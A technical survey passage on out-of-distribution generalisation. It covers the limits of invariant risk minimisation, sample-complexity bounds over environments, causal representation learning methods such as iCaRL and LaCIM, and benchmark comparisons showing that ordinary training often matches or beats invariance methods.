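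The theorem proves that a bad predictor can have a nearly optimal value of IRM's objective, so a good value doesn't guarantee robustness. It doesn't show that gradient descent on a neural network would find such a predictor. The network would have to undo f, locate the training means and change its rule in a region where it has almost no data. Similarly, in ordinary learning, for any training set there is a function that fits it perfectly and fails everywhere else, yet neural networks often predict well on new data from the same distribution.

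Lopez-Paz, one of IRM's inventors, makes a related point about language models in *Against All Likelihood* (2026). A transformer that has learned to add three-digit binary numbers without error may still fail on four-digit numbers, because "nothing in the learning objective constrains behavior outside the training domain". What it does with four-digit numbers depends on its architecture and training.

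The training procedure can sometimes favour invariance. *The Implicit Bias of Heterogeneity towards Invariance* (Xu, 2024) proves this for matrix sensing, the problem of recovering a matrix from measurements of it. Stochastic gradient descent with large steps, applied to one environment after another, reaches the invariant solution without any penalty, because the differences between environments make the spurious part oscillate instead of growing. This is an advantage over pooled training, where the same method learns the spurious part too. However, matrix sensing is far simpler than image classification, and the proof does not automatically carry over.

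Restricting the features can also exclude the false predictor, but mild restrictions do not. Requiring continuity fails because one can smooth the jump at the edge of each ball. Limiting the slope of the features fails too, because an environmental feature that is 0 inside a ball can still become large 30 units beyond it. Restricting the features to polynomials of a fixed degree would work, since a polynomial that is 0 throughout a ball is 0 everywhere. Such polynomials have finitely many coefficients, so it again makes sense to count how many environments are needed. However, they can undo f only if f has a suitable form. One could also recover the latent variables first, as Ng and Xie do, and then restrict the predictor to simple functions of them.

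Toyota and Fukumizu (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, give a positive result without a linear or Gaussian model. They take over Rojas-Carulla and colleagues' set of environments, with X₁ as the part of the data given which the distribution of Y is fixed, and X₂ as the rest. Solving IRM exactly over continuous functions, with invariance of the whole distribution of Y as the constraint, minimises the worst-case risk under four conditions:

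- Every continuous feature that is invariant in the training environments is invariant in all environments.
- The training environments together cover all values of X₁.
- The features have more dimensions than X₁.
- The density of Y given X₁ is continuous.

(The last condition is for squared loss. For classification, at least two labels must instead be possible at every value of X₁.)

The proof shows that a continuous feature can be invariant in all environments only if it is a function of X₁. The best predictor based on such features is the average of Y given X₁, which is also optimal in the worst case. The theorem treats X₁ and X₂ as coordinates of the data, but the result would still hold if they were mixed by a continuous function with a continuous inverse, because a feature can apply that inverse.

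The first condition excludes false features by assumption, and Toyota and Fukumizu say that nobody has yet found which training environments satisfy it in their general setting. Their theorem does not cover the penalised version of IRM, so it does not contradict Theorem 6.1. More recent work has also returned to easier observation conditions. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) cites both the failures of IRM's penalty and IRM's failures outside its intended setting. It shows that, under two conditions on the environments, the invariant subsets of covariates are exactly those that contain all the direct causes of Y and nothing downstream of Y.

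### Guarantees without causal structure

One can also drop the causal assumptions and suppose only that training and test environments are independent draws from the same distribution. Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, prove a bound for this case that applies to neural networks as well as linear models. For losses between 0 and 1, the average risk in new environments is at most the training risk plus terms for the complexity of the model and for sampling error. One of the sampling terms depends only on the number of environments n:

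3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)),

where the bound holds with probability 1 − 2δ. At 95% confidence and with five environments, this term alone is about 2, so the bound is useless. Reducing it to 0.1 takes about 2,000 environments, however many examples each one contains.

Li and colleagues challenge anyone who claims to improve on ERM to prove a faster rate of convergence, or to show that the chosen class of models can extrapolate. They expect the second option to require causal assumptions. In *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods*, Gouk, Bohdal and colleagues (2022) add lower bounds that hold for every method, and find that none can do significantly better than ERM in the settings they study. Wang, Wu and Zhang prove a lower bound on the number of training environments that any algorithm needs, and attribute the disappointing results of existing methods to having too few.

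Other methods can beat pooled training if the goal is to limit how often a predictor fails badly, rather than its average error. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (Dwork, Hu and Shao, 2025) compares a predictor with a 30% error rate in every environment to one with 0% in half of the environments and 50% in the rest. ERM picks the second because its average error is lower, at 25%, but only the first keeps the error rate at or below 30% everywhere. Minimising the largest error across the training environments picks the first.

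Their guarantee for this min-max method assumes that some available predictor stays below the threshold, by a margin, in every environment. With high probability, the share of new environments in which the chosen predictor exceeds the threshold is then at most of the order of

(D log²n + log(1/δ))/n.

Dwork and colleagues call D the domain shattering dimension. It is the size of the largest set of environments that the available predictors can split in every possible way, so that for each subset some predictor is good in the environments in that subset, by the margin, and bad in the others. They also prove a nearly matching lower bound for any algorithm, though for a slightly larger family of environments and a stricter threshold.

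D is at most proportional to the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class of predictors is. The class of all nonlinear functions has an infinite VC dimension, so the bound gives no finite number of environments for it, which is consistent with the failure in the three-environment example. The number is finite for a restricted class, though it could be enormous for large neural networks. D can be much smaller than the VC dimension when the environments are similar.

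Guarantees for new environments always require some restriction on those environments. *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (2025) shows that uniform convergence from observed to new environments fails without one, but that linear predictors become learnable once the processes behind the environments share enough structure. Like the guarantee of Parulekar and colleagues, these results offer little assurance about a reversal that almost never occurs under the distribution of environments.

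### Domain generalisation as a repeated game

In their paper on online learning, Rosenfeld and colleagues study shifts that an opponent chooses. Each possible test distribution is a mixture of the training environments with weights of the opponent's choice. In a single round this adds nothing to the usual worst case, because the risk of a mixture is the weighted average of the risks, and the worst average puts all its weight on one environment. They therefore repeat the game:

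1. The player chooses the parameters β of a predictor.
2. The opponent chooses the weights of the mixture.
3. The player suffers the risk of the predictor on that mixture, and can use what it revealed in later rounds.

After T rounds, the player's regret is the player's total risk minus that of the best fixed predictor in hindsight. If regret grows more slowly than T, the player's average risk per round approaches that of the best fixed predictor. The theorems assume that the risk in each environment is strongly convex in β, as it is for linear regression when no covariate is redundant.

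ERM here means retraining in each round on all the mixtures seen so far. For example, suppose β is a single number and the two environments have risks (β − 1)² and (β + 1)². The opponent picks a mixture by choosing x between −1 and 1, which gives risk (β − x)² plus a constant that does not affect regret. ERM plays the average m of the earlier values of x, and its regret grows by (x − m)²/t in round t. The opponent can always make (x − m)² at least 1, but never more than 4. If it does so in every round, total regret after T rounds is between one and four times 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T, a sum close to log T. Regret per round is then between 0.05 and 0.21 after 100 rounds, and at most 0.004 after 10,000.

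Theorem 1 shows that no algorithm can improve on this order of growth. Against the best opponent, regret is at least

(g²σ_min/(16σ_max²)) · log T.

Here σ_min and σ_max bound the curvature of the risks, and g is the steepest slope the opponent can force no matter where the player moves. The bound depends on how much the environments disagree, not directly on how many there are. Since ERM also achieves order log T, it is minimax-optimal up to a constant factor.

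Mixtures only interpolate between environments. To model extrapolation, Rosenfeld and colleagues, like Bellot and van der Schaar, use affine combinations, with weights as low as −α. Negative weights can make the combined risk nonconvex, which makes the game much harder. Rosenfeld and colleagues give an example with the risks β² and β⁴ + β²/(2α). With α = 0.1, the opponent can combine them into 0.6β² − 0.1β⁴, which is positive for small nonzero β but negative once β² exceeds 6. The opponent plays this combination whenever the player chooses β between −1 and 1, and plays β² otherwise. A player who stays in that range misses the large negative losses available at distant β, and one who leaves it incurs a loss of at least 1 each round. Either way, regret over T rounds is at least T/2, so no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret against an opponent who reacts to the player.

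If the opponent must fix the whole sequence in advance, sublinear regret is possible but NP-hard to achieve. The proof encodes a graph in two strongly convex risks whose combination has a minimum of 1/s, where s is the size of the graph's largest stable set (a set of vertices with no edges between them). An efficient player with sublinear regret would find s to within a factor of two, which is itself NP-hard.

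Even with unlimited computation, regret must grow at least as fast as √T. Follow-the-perturbed-leader attains this rate if it has an oracle that can approximately minimise non-convex functions. It adds a random linear function to the sum of the past risks and minimises the result, so it is a noisy version of ERM. Up to constants, regret per round after 10,000 rounds is about 0.01 at this rate, compared with 0.001 at the logarithmic rate. Extrapolation is therefore much harder computationally, but only moderately harder statistically.

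These results do not mean that ERM is as robust as the causal predictor. Regret only compares a predictor with the best fixed alternative on the same sequence, so it can be small while the risk is high. The player also learns the risk function after each round, whereas a hospital may have to use a model for months before it knows the outcomes.

The most important omission is any new relation between the variables, which reweighting cannot produce. In the running example, where X₂ = aY + N₂, take two training environments with a = 1 and a = 2, both with Var X₁ = 1. The covariance of Y and X₂ is 2 in the first and 4 in the second. Reaching −2, its value when a = −1, requires weights of 3 and −2. But the variance of X₂ is 3 in the first environment and 9 in the second, so these weights would give it a variance of −9. Variance cannot be negative, so the opponent cannot choose the environment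 with a = −1. A causal model includes this environment because it specifies which equation may change. Rosenfeld and colleagues take ERM's optimality in the game, together with its known failures in practice, as evidence that reweighting may be the wrong model for extrapolation to new environments.

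## Recovering the latent variables first

The guarantees for measured causes would apply to images if we could first recover the variables that generated the pixels. Causal representation learning tries to recover these latent variables Z, and usually the causal graph between them, from data X = f(Z). An analyst can then search the recovered variables for the causes of Y, for example with invariant causal prediction. Bing and colleagues proved that comparing the risks of predictors cannot identify Z, so the methods below use other information, mainly how the distribution of X changes between environments.

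### Why the data alone are not enough

Suppose that Z₁ and Z₂ are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1, and neither causes the other. Define

Z₁′ = (Z₁ + Z₂)/√2 and Z₂′ = (Z₁ − Z₂)/√2.

Z₁′ and Z₂′ are also independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. A model that starts from Z₁′ and Z₂′, undoes the rotation and then applies f gives exactly the same distribution of X as the true model. If Z₁ describes the animal in a photograph and Z₂ the landscape, both rotated variables mix the two, and no amount of data from this distribution would show that they are the wrong variables. The same problem arises with other distributions, because one can transform each latent variable into a Gaussian, rotate the pair and then reverse the transformations.

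Recovering independent variables from an unknown nonlinear mixture is called nonlinear independent component analysis. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed in 1999 that this is impossible without further assumptions. Ng and Xie point out that causal representation learning is even harder because its latent variables may also cause one another.

Zhang, Wang and Gu (2026) explain in *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* that the mixing function can absorb any invertible map of the latent space. An assumption therefore has to restrict that function or the distribution of Z until only harmless maps remain, such as reordering the variables.

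### What additional environments contribute

Keep the two independent Gaussians and add an environment in which the mean of Z₁ is 1. Write p₀ and p₁ for the densities in the two environments. The mixing function is the same in both, so, as in Montagna and Locatello's proof, its contribution cancels in the difference

log p₁(x) − log p₀(x) = z₁ − 0.5.

Someone who can estimate the two densities can recover Z₁ for any image without knowing f. They can recover Z₂ in the same way if a third environment shifts only Z₂.

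If each new environment instead shifts both means by unknown amounts, each difference gives a linear combination of Z₁ and Z₂. Two such environments determine the latent variables only up to an invertible linear map. Changes in the variances can remove this ambiguity because they add terms in Z₁² and Z₂² to the differences, but never a term in Z₁Z₂. The square of a wrongly recovered variable, such as Z₁ + Z₂, would contain a Z₁Z₂ term.

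### iCaRL

Lu and colleagues build their method, invariant causal representation learning (iCaRL), on this idea, but use the outcome as well as the environment to create differences. They assume that, given Y = y and environment e, the density of the latent variables belongs to an exponential family:

p(z | y, e) ∝ Q(z) exp[T(z)·λ(y, e)].

T(z) is a list of k statistics, such as z₁ and z₁². The coefficients λ may depend on y and e in any way, while Q and T are fixed. Taking differences of log densities, as above, leaves only T(z) multiplied by the change in λ. The theorem requires that:

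- The data are f(Z) plus independent noise, where f is injective and smooth.
- Each latent variable contributes at least two statistics.
- There are k + 1 combinations of y and e for which the changes in λ are linearly independent.

The latent variables can then be identified up to their order and a simple transformation of each. Ten Gaussian latent variables have at least 20 statistics, so identifying them with a binary label requires at least 11 environments.

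The third condition is easy to violate. In the running example, the statistics are X₁, X₁², X₂ and X₂², and their coefficients are y, −(1 + 1/Var X₁)/2, ay and −1/2. The last coefficient is constant as long as N₂ has variance 1, so the condition fails no matter how many values a takes. If that variance also changed, three suitably different environments would be enough.

Lu and colleagues also use a neural network to compute some of the statistics, which lets the latent variables depend on one another given Y but makes the theorem fragile. If the correlation between two Gaussian latent variables changes between environments, their product becomes one of the statistics. Any invertible linear map then gives another model of the same kind, so identification fails. The theorem does not cover this case because the type of network it allows cannot compute a product exactly. But such a network can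 approximate a product as closely as desired over any bounded range, and the difference could hardly be detected in a finite data set.

To find the causes of Y, the second stage tests every pair of recovered variables and keeps the pairs whose dependence increases after conditioning on Y, since causes become dependent given their common effect. If Y = Z₁ + Z₂ + N_Y and the three terms are independent with variance 1, the correlation between Z₁ and Z₂ goes from 0 to −0.5, so the rule keeps both. But Lu and colleagues allow the causes to affect each other. If Z₁ and Z₂ instead have a correlation of 0.62, they are independent given Y, and the rule rejects both. The rule can also keep an indirect cause, because conditioning on Y makes Z₁ and Z₃ dependent even if Z₃ affects Y only through Z₂. Invariant causal prediction would be a safer second stage, as long as the noise in Y doesn't change between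 environments.

The third stage trains a predictor on the selected variables. In a new environment, iCaRL searches for the latent values that best explain each data point and applies the predictor to them. Proposition 1 of Lu and colleagues states that, with unlimited data, the result is optimal across all environments. The proposition assumes that there are no hidden confounders and that the causes of Y can take every possible value in training.

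In a simulation with nonlinear mixing, iCaRL had a test error of 28, compared with 150 for invariant risk minimisation and 221 for ordinary training. All three did far worse than always predicting 0, which would have had an error of about 1 because Y had a variance of 1. Replacing iCaRL's first stage with a model that lacks the identification guarantee raised its error to about 1,175. With linear mixing, iCaRL's test error was 1.01, while both competitors predicted Y almost perfectly.

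### LaCIM

In *Recovering Latent Causal Factor for Generalization to Distributional Shifts*, Sun, Wu and colleagues avoid searching for causes by specifying in the model which latent factor causes Y. Their latent causal invariance model (LaCIM) has a causal factor S, which determines Y up to noise, and a background factor B, which does not affect Y. Both affect the image. A hidden variable C, such as the weather when someone took the photograph, makes S and B dependent, and only the distributions of C, S and B change between environments. The model does not cover the running example, because Y affects X₂ there.

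The theorem assumes that C has R possible values, that S and B are independent given C within each environment, and that both have exponential-family distributions. With m environments, it requires m ≥ R and

mR ≥ kq + 1,

where q is the number of dimensions of the larger factor and k the number of statistics per dimension. The environments must also differ enough in how C, S and B are distributed. The data then determine S up to order and simple transformations, without any contamination from B, and they determine the distribution of Y given S.

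For a numerical outcome, the theorem also requires the function from S to Y to be invertible, so S must be one-dimensional if Y is a single number. For labels, Sun and colleagues prove that identifiable models can approximate any smooth model of this kind arbitrarily well. This result is weaker because a non-identifiable model can also be the limit of identifiable ones.

LaCIM had the highest test accuracy in all of the paper's image comparisons. The table includes a version of the same network that does not separate S from B.

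| Data | Training environments | Ordinary training | IRM | Same network, S and B not separated | LaCIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs on grass or snow | 14 | 59.3% | 62.8% | 64.3% | 66.4% |
| Coloured digits | 2 | 91.9% | 92.9% | 93.6% | 96.6% |
| Brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, split by age | 2 | 62.1% | 62.2% | 62.7% | 63.8% |
| The same scans, split by a protein marker | 2 | 64.3% | 65.2% | 66.6% | 67.3% |

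On the brain scans, separating the factors adds only about one percentage point. The theorem also cannot explain the results with two environments. If m = 2, then R is at most 2 and kq at most 3, so a Gaussian S can have only one dimension, but S had several in the model for coloured digits.

### Interventions on latent variables

Neither iCaRL nor LaCIM requires knowledge of what happened in each environment. Other theorems assume that environments result from interventions on the latent variables, and what can be recovered depends on the kind of intervention. A hard intervention removes the influence of a variable's parents, while a soft one changes the mechanism but may leave that influence in place.

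Suppose Z₂ = Z₁ + N₂ and a soft intervention changes the variance of N₂. Define Z₂′ = Z₂ + Z₁ = 2Z₁ + N₂. The pair (Z₁, Z₂′) has the same graph as (Z₁, Z₂), and the intervention again changes only the noise of the second variable. We therefore cannot tell from the environments which pair is the true one. A hard intervention that sets Z₂ = N₂ identifies the true pair, because it makes Z₂ independent of Z₁ while Z₂′ still depends on Z₁.

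Now suppose Z₂ affects a third variable, Z₃ = Z₂ + N₃. Written with the wrong variable Z₂′, this becomes Z₃ = Z₂′ − Z₁ + N₃, so the graph needs an additional arrow from Z₁ to Z₃. A method that selects the graph with the fewest arrows can therefore reject Z₂′. Ambiguity remains only between a variable and those of its parents that also directly affect all of its children, called its surrounding parents.

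Ng and Xie compare existing theorems for soft interventions. The table summarises the main differences. "Several variables" means that an environment may change more than one mechanism at once.

| Interventions | Latent mechanisms | Mixing | What each recovered variable may contain | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One variable, unknown target | Linear | Linear | The true variable and its ancestors | Only which variables are ancestors of which |
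| One variable, unknown target | Nonlinear | Linear | The true variable and its surrounding parents | Complete |
| One variable, known which environments share a target | General | General | The true variable and its surrounding parents | Complete |
| Several variables, unknown targets | General | Linear | The true variable and its ancestors | Only which variables are ancestors of which |
| Several variables, unknown targets | General | General | The true variable and some of its neighbours | Undirected |

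Knowing which environments share a target amounts to knowing the targets, apart from the names of the variables, and that is a lot to know about unmeasured variables.

Even if the interventions are soft, a condition that removes causal influences between latent variables can substitute for a hard intervention. The review *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) describes a recent result for linear Gaussian latent variables whose coefficients and noise vary with the context. These variables are identifiable up to order and scale if the causal influences between them vanish in one reference condition and the contexts vary enough. Jiang, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2026) make a similar assumption about cells in *Learning Latent Dynamical Causal Processes for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction*. For each latent variable that responds to perturbations, some perturbation must remove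 the influence of its parents.

### General environments and nonparametric mixing

Ng and Xie's theorem allows soft interventions on several unknown variables at once and almost any smooth, invertible mixing function. It guarantees recovery of the complete directed graph, whereas earlier work under these conditions recovered only an undirected one. The theorem requires each latent variable to equal a function of its parents plus Gaussian noise, though a second theorem lets the size of the noise depend on the parents. The distribution must also be faithful to the graph, and the density of the latent variables must be positive everywhere.

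Differences between environments can reveal derivatives of the latent log density, which is a constant minus a sum of terms

(zᵢ − fᵢ(parents of zᵢ))²/(2σᵢ²).

A variable with no effects appears only in its own term, so the second derivative in that variable is constant and the third derivatives are 0. A variable with an effect also appears inside the nonlinear function of its child, which generally makes the third derivatives nonzero. The procedure finds a variable without effects, identifies its parents, sets it aside and repeats the search among the rest. If all the functions were linear in every environment, the third derivatives would be 0 for every variable and give no direction.

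The number of environments is the main cost. The theorem needs at least

3n + 3E + T − 2S + 1,

where n is the number of latent variables and S the number without effects. E and T count the edges and triangles in the undirected graph that joins each variable to its parents and joins parents that share a child. A chain of three variables needs 14 environments, a chain of ten needs 56, and ten variables that all affect one another in order need 284. The only evidence that the method works in practice comes from simulations with three latent variables.

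The recovered variables are still mixed with surrounding parents, but this need not harm prediction. Suppose Y = Z₂ + N_Y and the method returns Z₁ and Z₂ + Z₁. Regressing Y on the second variable alone would be wrong, but regressing on both can subtract Z₁ and recover the causal predictor. The analyst therefore has to include recovered ancestors as well as direct causes.

### Discrete latent variables

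Zhang and colleagues need only one environment because they assume the latent variables are discrete. Three binary variables, for example, have eight joint states, and an invertible map can only permute them. This leaves 40,320 possible maps instead of infinitely many. Restrictions on how the latent variables affect the data then reduce this number.

For K binary latent variables, their theorem requires that:

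- Every combination of latent values has positive probability, and the distribution is faithful to the latent graph.
- The observed variables are independent of one another given the latent ones.
- Each observed variable takes systematically higher values when all its latent causes equal 1 than when any of them equals 0.
- There are two separate groups of K observed variables in which each latent variable has its own assigned measurement. Every latent variable must also affect at least one observed variable outside these groups.
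- The set of observed variables that one latent variable affects never contains the whole set that another affects.

In the example with three latent variables, the last condition and the structure of the measurements reduce the 40,320 permutations to 48, which reorder the variables or swap the meanings of 0 and 1. The condition on higher values excludes the swaps, leaving six orders of the variables. The theorem holds for all parameter values except a set of measure zero, and for a wide range of continuous, count and binary data.

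The conditions suit an exam in which each question tests a few skills. They suit photographs less well, because neighbouring pixels usually remain dependent even after conditioning on a few binary facts about the scene. The theorem also identifies the latent graph only up to Markov equivalence, so graphs with the same conditional independences cannot be distinguished. For example, with two dependent latent variables, the theorem does not determine which one causes the other.

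Data from different environments could determine such directions. Garg, Stettler and colleagues (2026), in *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains*, develop a Bayesian method for discrete latent variables with soft interventions on several unknown targets. They explain that clusters in the data, even when identifiable, are not enough to recover the latent variables, since eight clusters may come from three binary variables or from one variable with eight values. Their method therefore assumes that only a few mechanisms change in each environment. With finite data, the method tended to fit random fluctuations with many weak interventions, so they also require each intervention to have a minimum effect.

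Garg and colleagues applied the method to the World Values Survey of 2017 to 2022, treating each country as an environment. It found latent variables that they interpret as economic hardship, demographics and cultural conservatism, with the first two affecting the third. This agrees with an established map of cultural differences, but nobody knows the true latent variables behind the survey answers.

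### From identification to extrapolation

Knowing the latent variables on the training data is not enough to predict outside it. In the earlier example of a sensor that records e^Z, extending the learned curve in a straight line gave wrong predictions, even though Y was linear in Z. Identifying Z up to a simple transformation does not solve this, because the method may return e^Z itself. The recovered variable may also have a different relation to Z on images unlike any in training.

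Lu and colleagues, like Ng and Xie, avoid the problem by assuming that the latent variables can take every value in training. But a standard Gaussian variable exceeds 5 only about once in 3.5 million draws, so a real data set would probably contain no values that large.

Saengkyongam, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Representations for Intervention Extrapolation*, prove that a form of extrapolation is possible. In their model, a measured variable A acts on the latent variables:

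Z = MA + V, X = f(Z), Y = m(Z) + U.

A is independent of V and U, but V and U may depend on each other, so hidden confounding is allowed. The aim is to predict Y when someone sets A to a value a* outside the training range.

Take Z = A + V with V a standard Gaussian, m(z) = z² and A between −1 and 1 in training. The average of Y given A = a is a² + 1. A regression of Y on A learns this curve between −1 and 1, but extending it in a straight line from a = 1 predicts 6 at a = 3, where the correct value is 10. An analyst who knows Z can find the correct value. V can take any value, so the training data contain information about m at every z. Since A has a linear effect on Z, the analyst also knows that setting A = 3 shifts the distribution of Z to that of 3 + V. Averaging m over this distribution gives 10.

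When Z is latent, the method searches for an invertible encoder φ such that the average of φ(X) given A is a linear function of A. Saengkyongam and colleagues prove that this condition holds exactly when φ recovers Z up to an affine map, meaning a linear map plus a constant. In the example, an encoder that returned Z³ would fail because the average of (a + V)³ is a³ + 3a, which is not linear in a. The proof assumes that A varies over a region without gaps and that f and the density of V satisfy smoothness conditions.

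The method then applies the first two steps of Gnecco and colleagues' procedure, using φ(X) instead of the covariates, to separate the effect of Z from the confounding. For a new value a*, it averages the estimated effect over the predicted distribution of φ(X) and corrects for a constant. An extension predicts Y for an individual image if the analyst knows a*.

The theorem could cover a hospital that keeps only photographs of its wards, if someone also records staff shortages and these have a linear effect on days in bed. However, A needs at least as many dimensions as Z, the latent variables, and must move them in every direction. Lighting also affects the photographs, so something that influences the lighting would have to be recorded separately. The theorem also assumes that the images contain no noise.

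In simulations with up to ten latent variables, the method had much smaller errors than a neural network that predicted Y from A, and it did about as well as a version that was given Z. It extrapolated better when the training range of A was wider.

The table compares the assumptions of these methods. It includes a theorem by Buchholz and colleagues, whose method appears in the real-world test below.

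| Method | Environments | Mixing | What is recovered | Theorem about test error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iCaRL (Lu and colleagues) | k + 1 different combinations of outcome and environment | Injective and smooth, with additive noise | Latent variables up to order and simple transformations | Yes, if training covers all values of the causes |
| LaCIM (Sun and colleagues) | m ≥ R and mR ≥ kq + 1 | Invertible and smooth, with additive noise | Causal factor, separate from the background | The true distribution of Y given S, but no error bound |
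| Buchholz and colleagues | An intervention on each latent variable alone | Nonlinear, without noise | Linear Gaussian latent variables up to order and scale, and their graph | No |
| Ng and Xie | At least 3n + 3E + T − 2S + 1, with unknown interventions | Invertible and smooth | Latent variables mixed with surrounding parents, and their graph | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | One | Sparse, with measurements independent given the latent variables | Discrete latent variables up to order, and their graph up to Markov equivalence | No |
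| Jiang and colleagues | 2d + 1 for d latent variables that respond to perturbations | Invertible and smooth | Responsive variables up to order and scale, the others up to a linear map | No |
| Saengkyongam and colleagues | A measured A that varies continuously and has at least as many dimensions as Z | Injective and smooth, without noise | Latent variables up to an affine map | Yes, the correct average of Y for new values of A |

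### Checking the assumptions

A method can fit the data well without finding the right variables. In the earlier example of two independent Gaussians, if the second environment raises both means by 1, an analyst who believes that it shifts only one latent variable will recover a multiple of Z₁ + Z₂ as that variable. The resulting model fits both environments perfectly.

Some conditions are easier to examine, since an analyst can count the environments, or check in a fitted discrete model whether one latent variable affects everything that another does. These checks are useful only if the rest of the model is correct. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) stress in *Position*, a paper on interpreting language models, that the variation in the data also limits what can be recovered. If the sentiment and topic of a text always change together, no method can recover them separately.

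Testing directly whether a method recovers the latent variables requires data in which those variables are known. *CausalVerse* (2025) provides realistic simulated images with known latent variables, because most earlier evaluations used either simplistic synthetic data or real tasks in which the latent variables were unknown.

*Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) uses a real optical experiment as a test. A light source shines through two rotating polarisers onto a camera. The latent variables are the five settings that the experimenters control: the brightness of the red, green and blue light and the angles of the polarisers. Different settings give different images, and an ordinary network trained on the true settings recovered them reliably from new images, so the images contain the necessary information.

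Gamella and colleagues tested the method of Buchholz and colleagues on 60,000 real images from six environments, with interventions chosen to match the method's assumptions. The average correlation between recovered and true variables was 0.285, where 1 would be perfect. It was 0.891 on images from a noise-free simulator of the same experiment. The graph recovered from the real images also changed greatly between random starts. Gamella and colleagues attribute the failure to camera and lamp noise, which does not have the additive form that some theorems allow.

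Two other types of method, one using several simultaneous views and the other using sequences over time, also failed to recover the settings consistently. The multi-view method did not recover a polariser's angle even though one view contained a sensor reading almost perfectly correlated with it. Most of the methods failed even on the simulated data. Because the experimenters chose the distribution of the settings, the test provides little evidence about whether assumptions on latent causal graphs hold in nature. But a method that fails in such a controlled experiment is unlikely to work on hospital images.

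Jiang and colleagues report a more favourable result for single cells. Their model describes how latent cellular programs change over time after a genetic perturbation, and how those programs produce the measured gene activity. On real data from CRISPR gene-editing experiments, it predicted the effects of unseen perturbations better than existing methods.

Their theorem does not explain this success. It assumes that the model matches the distribution of a cell's gene activity given its activity at the previous time point. The experiments measure different cells at each time point, so the data do not determine that distribution. The theorem also covers only perturbations that occur in the data. Even an analyst who knew every latent program would need a further assumption to predict which programs a new perturbation will change, and by how much.

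## How invariance methods perform on real data

On real data, methods that enforce invariance have rarely beaten ordinary training (ERM) in new environments. On tabular data, models restricted to likely causes have usually done worse than models that use every column. These results are consistent with the theorems, which concern worst cases and assume that enough variables have been measured, but it is unclear which assumption fails in practice.

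### Image benchmarks

The influential 2020 paper *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, by Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, compared methods on seven image datasets, each with several environments, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. They trained each method on all but one environment and tested it on the remaining one. Earlier papers had chosen hyperparameters (settings such as the penalty weight λ) in different ways, which made their results hard to compare. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz applied the same selection rules to every method and found that none beat ERM by more than one percentage point on average.

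Later comparisons gave similar results. *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024) compares published results on WILDS, a collection of datasets with shifts from real applications. Most methods, including IRM, performed about as well as ERM, although the paper's own method improved on ERM in almost all the datasets. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) still describes ERM as often better than causal methods on realistic benchmarks. The paper's explanation is that the available environments are usually not enough to identify the invariant features, and that even the right invariant features may predict poorly in the one environment that matters to the user.

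One objection to these benchmarks is that they measure average accuracy over a few test environments, which the causal guarantees do not cover. In the running example, where X₂ = aY + N₂, the regression 0.5X₁ + 0.5X₂, fitted at a = 1, has risks of 0.875, 0.5 and 0.5 at a = 0.5, 1 and 2, while the causal predictor X₁ always has a risk of 1. On a benchmark with these three test environments, the regression would do better in every one. Adding a fourth with a = −1 raises the regression's average risk to 1.34, which is higher than the causal predictor's.

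*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) provides some evidence for this objection. On real-world datasets, its method was competitive in average accuracy but had the highest accuracy in the worst environment. The paper lists more real datasets with worst-case behaviour as future work.

Hyperparameters are also difficult to choose. Choosing λ by accuracy in the training environments tends to favour small values, because features like X₂ are useful there. TCRI's method did better when hyperparameters were selected using measures of conditional independence instead of validation accuracy. But a researcher who uses the test environment to choose λ is no longer testing generalisation to an unseen environment.

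### Causal covariates in tables

With tabular data one can test the causal predictor more directly, by dropping columns. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, did this for 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset came with environments intended for research on generalisation. They used three nested sets of covariates:

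- Causal covariates are those that they most strongly believed to influence the outcome.
- Arguably causal covariates also include those with a plausible but less certain influence, even if the outcome might affect them too.
- The full set adds covariates that the outcome probably affects, and any others in the table.

Across the 16 datasets, models with all the covariates Pareto-dominated those with either smaller set, meaning they were at least as good in both the training and the new environments, and better in at least one. More covariates provide more information, so the advantage in the training environments is unsurprising. Invariance theory would not predict an advantage in new environments, at least under strong shifts.

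In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy and colleagues divided the covariates in the same way, using datasets from the TableShift benchmark. They compared two ERM models, an ordinary neural network and XGBoost, with three methods designed for distribution shift. XGBoost adds up many decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Group DRO minimises the largest risk among the training environments, and VREX is a version of risk extrapolation. The table shows average accuracy in percent, from their May 2025 preprint.

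| Method | Training environments, all covariates | New environments, causal | New environments, arguably causal | New environments, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 85.22 | 69.92 | 76.72 | 77.00 |
| Neural network | 83.64 | 69.70 | 73.84 | 73.29 |
| Group DRO | 78.40 | 69.61 | 73.49 | 72.28 |
| IRM | 71.17 | 61.21 | 62.96 | 64.89 |
| VREX | 59.74 | 56.62 | 63.53 | 63.06 |

These models were not tuned. Each result is an average over five random choices of hyperparameters, and the preprint is inconsistent about whether the overall averages cover six datasets or eight. The slides for the conference version, presented at ICLR 2026, repeat the preprint's figures for new environments. Paper Notes, a website that summarises papers, gives lower figures for the conference version, but the ranking is the same: 72.90 for XGBoost with all covariates, 64.35 with causal covariates only, and 62.75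 for IRM.

Adding the arguably causal covariates raises XGBoost's accuracy in new environments by 6.8 points, and adding the remaining covariates raises it by only another 0.3. The remaining covariates slightly reduce accuracy for the neural network, Group DRO and VREX. The results therefore support using the arguably causal covariates more clearly than they support using every covariate.

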